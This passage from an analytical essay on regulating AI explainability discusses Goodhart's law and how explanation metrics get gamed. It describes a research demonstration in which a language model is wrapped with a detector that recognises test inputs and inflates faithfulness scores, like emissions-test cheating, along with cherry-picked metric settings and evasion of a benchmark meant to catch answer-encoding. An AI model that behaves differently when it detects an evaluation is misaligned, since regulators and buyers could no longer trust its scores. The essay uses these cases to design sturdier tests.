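People who want measurable duties argue that companies can satisfy a vague duty on paper. BEUC warns that without clear guidelines, the right in Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation". A bank could send every rejected applicant a letter listing "income" and "credit history" and claim to have given a meaningful explanation. BEUC proposes a practical standard, though not a numerical pass mark. The explanation should enable consumers to recognize a possible violation of their rights and decide whether to complain.

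A regulator could test that by showing people a set of explanation letters, some from decisions that broke a rule, and asking them which decisions they would challenge.

A numerical requirement would also let companies know in advance whether they comply. Inspectors in two countries could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same heatmap is "sufficiently transparent". Courts can enforce a duty without a number, as the phone-contract ruling shows. But that ruling came about three years after the Austrian court's request, and a hospital choosing an X-ray tool can't wait that long.

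Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, agree that regulators have to set some standards in advance, but doubt that metrics alone are enough. They argue that a metric is always a proxy for what we want to assess. A self-driving car could have fewer accidents than human drivers but more fatal ones, so whether we judged it safer would depend on which accidents we counted. Metrics of overall performance also reveal little about an individual case. After a misdiagnosis, a court wants to know what happened and whether someone should have acted differently, which it can't learn from the tool's average score.

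Reed and colleagues' argument about context is a stronger objection to a universal threshold. They argue that what matters legally is whether the person entitled to an explanation can understand it. An explanation that is perfectly clear to another developer may leave a user with no understanding of how the system works. A tool therefore has no single level of comprehensibility that a regulator could compare with a threshold.

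Leaflet testing partly answers this objection, because the pass mark is the same for every leaflet but the questions are written for each medicine and answered by people who might use it. Regulators could do the same for AI, with different questions for radiologists, emergency physicians and patients. Using the same pass mark for every question is harder to justify. Four wrong answers out of 20 may be tolerable for a question about how the tool's developers chose their training data, but not for one about which patients the tool is unsafe for.

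A regulator could require developers to test comprehension and publish the results for each question and user group. It could set pass marks only for the few messages that could seriously harm someone if misunderstood, and hospitals could compare the other results and decide what they need. The regulator should approve the questions before testing, because a developer whose sales depend on the results has an incentive to choose easy ones.

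## What happens when an explainability score becomes a target

A developer that chooses easy questions can pass a comprehension test without making its tool easier to understand. This is an example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, trace the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in 1975. Central banks had tried to control inflation by setting targets for monetary figures that rose and fell with it, but in most cases the relationship broke down once the figure became a target.

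In the 2000s, emergency departments in English hospitals had a target of seeing patients within four hours. According to official figures, they met it for 90% of patients, but in a survey only 69% of patients reported being seen that quickly. Some hospitals left people queuing in ambulances, or moved stretchers into hallways and counted them as beds.

### Selection and gaming

A score used as a target can mislead even if everyone is honest. Suppose a hospital tests ten X-ray tools that physicians understand equally well, so that in the long run they would correctly predict 75% of each tool's outputs. If each test consists of 100 independent predictions, the scores will vary by chance, and the highest of the ten will be about 82% on average. If the hospital buys the tool with the highest score and tests it again, the new score will probably be close to 75%, because the first was high only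 by chance.

A high score usually reflects both luck and a real difference in quality between tools. If half the variation in scores comes from real differences and half from unrelated errors, and both follow bell curves, a tool that scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points better than average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that the effect of selecting for high scores depends on the kind of error in the score. They treat a score as the sum of true quality and an error. When both follow bell curves and quality varies more than the error, selecting higher scores still selects higher quality, although the score becomes less useful for ranking the remaining candidates. They also analyze a case where errors are occasionally enormous and the largest occur where quality is lowest. Selecting the very highest scores then selects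 the worst candidates. A heatmap method that marks scattered pixels might be an example, if it gets an excellent deletion score only because the speckle left by deletion confuses the model.

Gaming differs from luck because someone is working only to raise the score. A second test usually exposes a lucky result but not a gamed one, since whatever raised the score the first time can raise it again.

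Researchers can sometimes game a score just by choosing the test settings. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three explanation methods using a faithfulness score similar to the deletion score. They allowed only settings common in published research, such as replacing pixels with noise or with a blur. On a set of small chest X-ray images used for detecting pneumonia, they could make any of the three methods score best by changing these settings.

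| Settings | Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | Simple gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favor Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favor simple gradients | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favor KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

With only 18 combinations of settings to try, a vendor could run them all, publish the most flattering result and truthfully say that it had followed common practice. But this doesn't always work. On a set of ordinary photographs, simple gradients ranked first whichever method the researchers tried to favor.

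### Near-perfect scores without better explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Jennifer Hsia and colleagues raised two standard faithfulness scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, almost to the maximum without improving any explanations. Comprehensiveness depends on how the model responds to a text without its highlighted words, and sufficiency depends on how it responds to those words alone. These altered texts don't look like ordinary ones, so the researchers trained a detector to recognize them.

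They then wrapped the original model in a program that used the detector. For an ordinary text, the program returned the model's usual answer. It gave that answer complete confidence when it received only the highlighted words, and zero confidence when those words were missing. A car that runs more cleanly whenever it detects an emissions test works the same way.

If we count sufficiency so that higher is better, the two scores add up to at most 1. The table shows their average sum over four ways of highlighting words, one of them random.

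| Task | Original model | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Judging movie reviews | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Answering yes-or-no questions | 0.05 | 0.88 |

On both tasks, the model performed as well as before. It lost up to 1.5 points on two of the other three datasets, presumably because the detector sometimes mistook an ordinary text for a partial one. On the movie reviews, random highlights scored 0.77 with the wrapper, while the best real method scored 0.37 without it, so a buyer who trusted the scores would have preferred the random highlights.

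Hsia and colleagues also evaded a benchmark designed to detect explanations that encode the model's answer in their choice of words. They selected words using only the model's answer and each word's frequency in the training texts, and the benchmark did not flag the resulting explanations.

They accept that people will work hard to raise a score, since a benchmark exists to encourage that, but they require that serious efforts within the rules also produce the improvement people want. They consider ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, a success because researchers could reduce the error rate only by making real advances in computer vision. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency fail this requirement.

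The experiment shows what a determined developer could do, not that any developer has done it. An auditor with access to the code would probably notice the detector, but a hospital that saw only the scores would not.

### How a valid score can wear out

Schuff and colleagues argue that a valid explainability score can become less valid once developers start building systems to maximize it, because the new systems may no longer resemble the ones researchers used to validate it.

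One study tested whether an explainability score tracks human ratings less closely after it becomes a target. It used ten systems from a public question-answering leaderboard and calculated the correlation between their official scores and people's ratings within a 12-month window, which it moved along the submission dates. The correlations fell from moderately positive to weak, and some became negative.

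This is suggestive, but each window can have contained only some of the ten systems, and only five people rated each system, so the decline could be chance. It could also come from selection, since a correlation tends to weaken when all the systems score close to the top, even if nobody has gamed the score. Whatever the cause, a hospital shouldn't assume that a correlation found among old systems still holds among new ones.

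### A rule that physicians must catch 90% of errors

Suppose a regulator requires physicians to catch at least 90% of the X-ray tool's errors. In a fair test with equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors, emergency physicians catch 95% of the obvious ones and 45% of the subtle ones, or 70% overall. The developer can still pass without improving the explanations. These figures are invented.

| Test | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected |
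|---|---|---|
| Fair test | 70% | 15% |
| Nine out of ten errors are obvious | 90% | 15% |
| Experienced radiologists take the test | 91% | 10% |
| A banner says "This tool is often wrong" | 91% | 60% |

The banner changes only the physicians' response bias, but the rule doesn't count the correct flags they reject.

The test also has to be large enough. If physicians catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the tool passes with exactly 90%, but the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 70% to 97%. The interval would be wider if the same few physicians made all the judgments.

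If physicians would catch 80% of a tool's errors in the long run, the tool has about a 21% chance of passing such a test. If the developer can try three times with new physicians and errors, the chance of passing at least once is about 50%. A tool with a true catch rate of exactly 90% fails about a third of the time. Even if physicians caught every error, the test would need 35 errors for the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 90%.

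A more basic problem is that the rule can penalize improvement. Suppose a developer fixes most of its tool's obvious errors but none of the subtle ones, and physicians catch each kind at the same rate as before. These are invented results for 10,000 X-rays.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors, 95% caught | 180 | 20 |
| Subtle errors, 50% caught | 20 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 181 of 200 (90.5%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
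| Errors missed | 19 | 11 |

The new version lets fewer errors reach patients, but it fails the rule and the old version passes.

Physicians may also become less alert as errors get rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labeling images missed a larger share of what they were looking for when it appeared less often. In one experiment, they missed more than half when it appeared in 10% of the images.

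*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents, found that participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, and only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. The samples are small, but they suggest that a visible mistake makes people more careful only briefly. A test with many planted errors may therefore overestimate how many errors physicians would catch in ordinary work.

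The regulator could instead limit the number of missed errors per 10,000 X-rays, which would reward the developer for preventing errors. That would probably be a better safety rule, but it measures how well the tool and its users perform together and provides little information about explainability.

### Combining several measures into one score

A regulator might hope to prevent gaming by combining several measures. Here are two invented tools, scored for faithfulness and comprehension.

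| | Faithfulness | Comprehension | Equal weights | 40% faithfulness, 60% comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 72 |
| Tool B | 65 | 80 | 72.5 | 74 |

Tool A ranks first when the weights are equal, but a small change to the weights puts tool B first. Both sets of weights are choices rather than properties of the tools, so a developer that can influence the weights may find it easier to change them than to improve its product.

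In simulated data from *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (2026), detailed text explanations rank first when the combined score mainly rewards efficient comprehension, and spoken analogies do better as the score gives more weight to well-calibrated trust. The paper describes the trade-off as insensitive to the weights, but a buyer asking which style is better would get a different answer depending on how the score was weighted.

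The choice of measure can matter as much as the weights. In the leaderboard study, one question-answering system ranked fourth among the ten real systems on the official score and third on people's usability ratings. But it ranked last on a score for whether the answer appeared in the sentences it cited as its explanation.

Weights matter most when candidates have similar scores, which is also when a buyer is most likely to rely on the ranking. *ABAQUS* (2026) ranks languages by the resources available for building language technology. Randomly raising or lowering its six weights by up to half barely changed the ranking (an average correlation of 0.989 with the original). But within one band of scores, equal weights produced a very different order (a correlation of 0.22).

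An average score can hide a group of people who understand nothing. Suppose 80 radiologists and 20 emergency physicians take a simulation test on which guessing would score 50%. The radiologists score 95% and the emergency physicians 50%. The average is 86%, which looks good, although a fifth of the users learned nothing from the explanations.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to report several measures separately. Thomas and Uminsky cite a law firm, Clifford Chance, that stopped basing bonuses only on billable hours and used seven criteria instead, since it is harder to game several measures at once. If a banner on the X-ray tool made users suspicious of every flag, a rise in rejected correct flags would reveal the problem immediately. However, reporting several measures requires more testing and doesn't produce a clear winner.

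Schuff and colleagues propose a ranking that needs no weights. A system shares first place if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. When they applied this to people's ratings and completion times, eight of 15 systems tied for first, including an artificial system that gave random answers but cited the right facts. With enough measures, almost every system ties for first, and a developer can get there by excelling at just one measure.

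For computed scores, Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every accepted combination of settings and averaging the ranks. A vendor then can't pick a favorable setting, but the ranking takes a lot of computation. Someone also has to decide which settings are acceptable, and a method's average rank can change when a competitor joins the comparison.

Fresh test cases deal well with selection, because a score that was high by luck usually drops on a second test. They also stop developers from tuning a tool to cases they have already seen. But experts have to find new X-rays and establish the correct diagnoses each time, and fresh cases don't stop every kind of gaming. Hsia and colleagues' detector worked on new texts because it recognized the form of the test.

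Keeping the whole procedure secret would make the test harder to game, but outsiders couldn't check whether it was any good. Computer security researchers have long debated a similar problem. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes their consensus that secrecy is a poor main defense, and that a system should remain secure even if attackers know its design. A regulator could apply the same principle by publishing the method and the scoring rules and keeping only the next set of X-rays secret.

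Independent testers can prevent a developer from choosing easy errors or unusually skilled physicians for the test. The patient survey in England revealed a gap of 21 points, which shows the value of a second source of data. Testers are less independent if developers pay them and can choose among them, because a strict tester may lose customers. A regulator could assign testers and charge developers a fixed fee, though this would burden small companies.

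Reporting results by user group would reveal the emergency physicians' score of 50%, but scores for small groups are imprecise. As with the medicine leaflets, 20 people give only a rough estimate, so if 100 people are split into five groups of 20, each group's score is much less precise than the overall average. Using more groups also makes it more likely that one will score badly by chance.

Retesting after updates catches changes in the tool, but if every small correction requires a new study, a developer may delay corrections that would help patients. Schuff and colleagues add that researchers should periodically retest the score itself. If a hospital uses a faithfulness score in place of a comprehension test, someone needs to check occasionally that the two still rise and fall together.

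Minimum levels remove some of the pressure that rankings create. A developer whose tool comfortably exceeds the minimum gains nothing from another half point, so they have less reason to game the score, but also no reason to improve the tool further. A developer whose tool is just below the minimum has a strong reason to cheat. Thomas and Uminsky describe how results crowd around a threshold when a target matters enough. Such crowding may be acceptable for a few safety-critical facts, because it is more important that every tool is adequate than that one is excellent.

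Finally, evaluators can ask people for comments. In the leaderboard study, one participant complained that a question was about two players but the system had answered for only one. Comments like this can reveal problems nobody had thought to measure, but they take time to read and can't easily serve as a pass mark.

### The case for an imperfect target

Without a target, a developer can present whatever evidence makes its tool look good, and current legal requirements for explanations do little to prevent this. Thomas and Uminsky don't recommend abandoning metrics, because people can use data to correct their hunches. The English survey shows that the official waiting times were misleading, but not that patients would have waited less without the target.

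Some targets are also much harder to game than others. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, studied tests that insert a word into a question and check whether a language model's explanation mentions it. One test counts only the insertions that changed the model's answer. A model can get a perfect score on it by repeating the whole question in every explanation, which doesn't help the reader identify what mattered. Another test calculates the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Repeating the question earns no credit on that test, because the model mentions irrelevant words as often as relevant ones. The researchers prove that no explanation can score above zero in the long run if its mentions are unrelated to what influenced the answer, which rules out the simplest tricks but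 not necessarily cleverer ones.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained two small language models on a target based on this correlation. They inserted random words or hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". A model earned a reward for mentioning an insertion that had changed its answer or for leaving out one that had not. The correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and reached 0.69 on datasets not used in training.

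These are large gains, and the models did not make them by copying more of the question. But their explanations became shorter, which Cheah and colleagues warn may remove context that people need, and nobody tested whether people understood the models any better. Training on one kind of insertion helped little with the other. The best result was a correlation of 0.18 on hints for a model trained on random words, and the second model did not show the same effect. The researchers also determined which insertions mattered before training, so the models may have improved partly by changing their answers to fit those labels. Karvonen and colleagues, writing a month later, knew of no training of this kind that had been shown to work in a completely new setting.

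The choice between similar targets can matter too. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training a model to behave in line with its own explanations. Afterward, a predictor that never saw the explanations was right 78.5% of the time, up from 73.0%, because the model's behavior had become more predictable in general. That improvement could raise a developer's score if the target were raw accuracy on a simulation test, but not if it were the accuracy gained by seeing the explanations. Predictable behavior may still be good for users, so a regulator would have to decide whether to reward it separately.

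Before adopting any score as a target, a regulator could pay an independent team to raise it by any means the team could find, then test physicians' comprehension of the resulting explanations. If the score went up and comprehension didn't, the regulator would have found the problem before developers built their products around the score.
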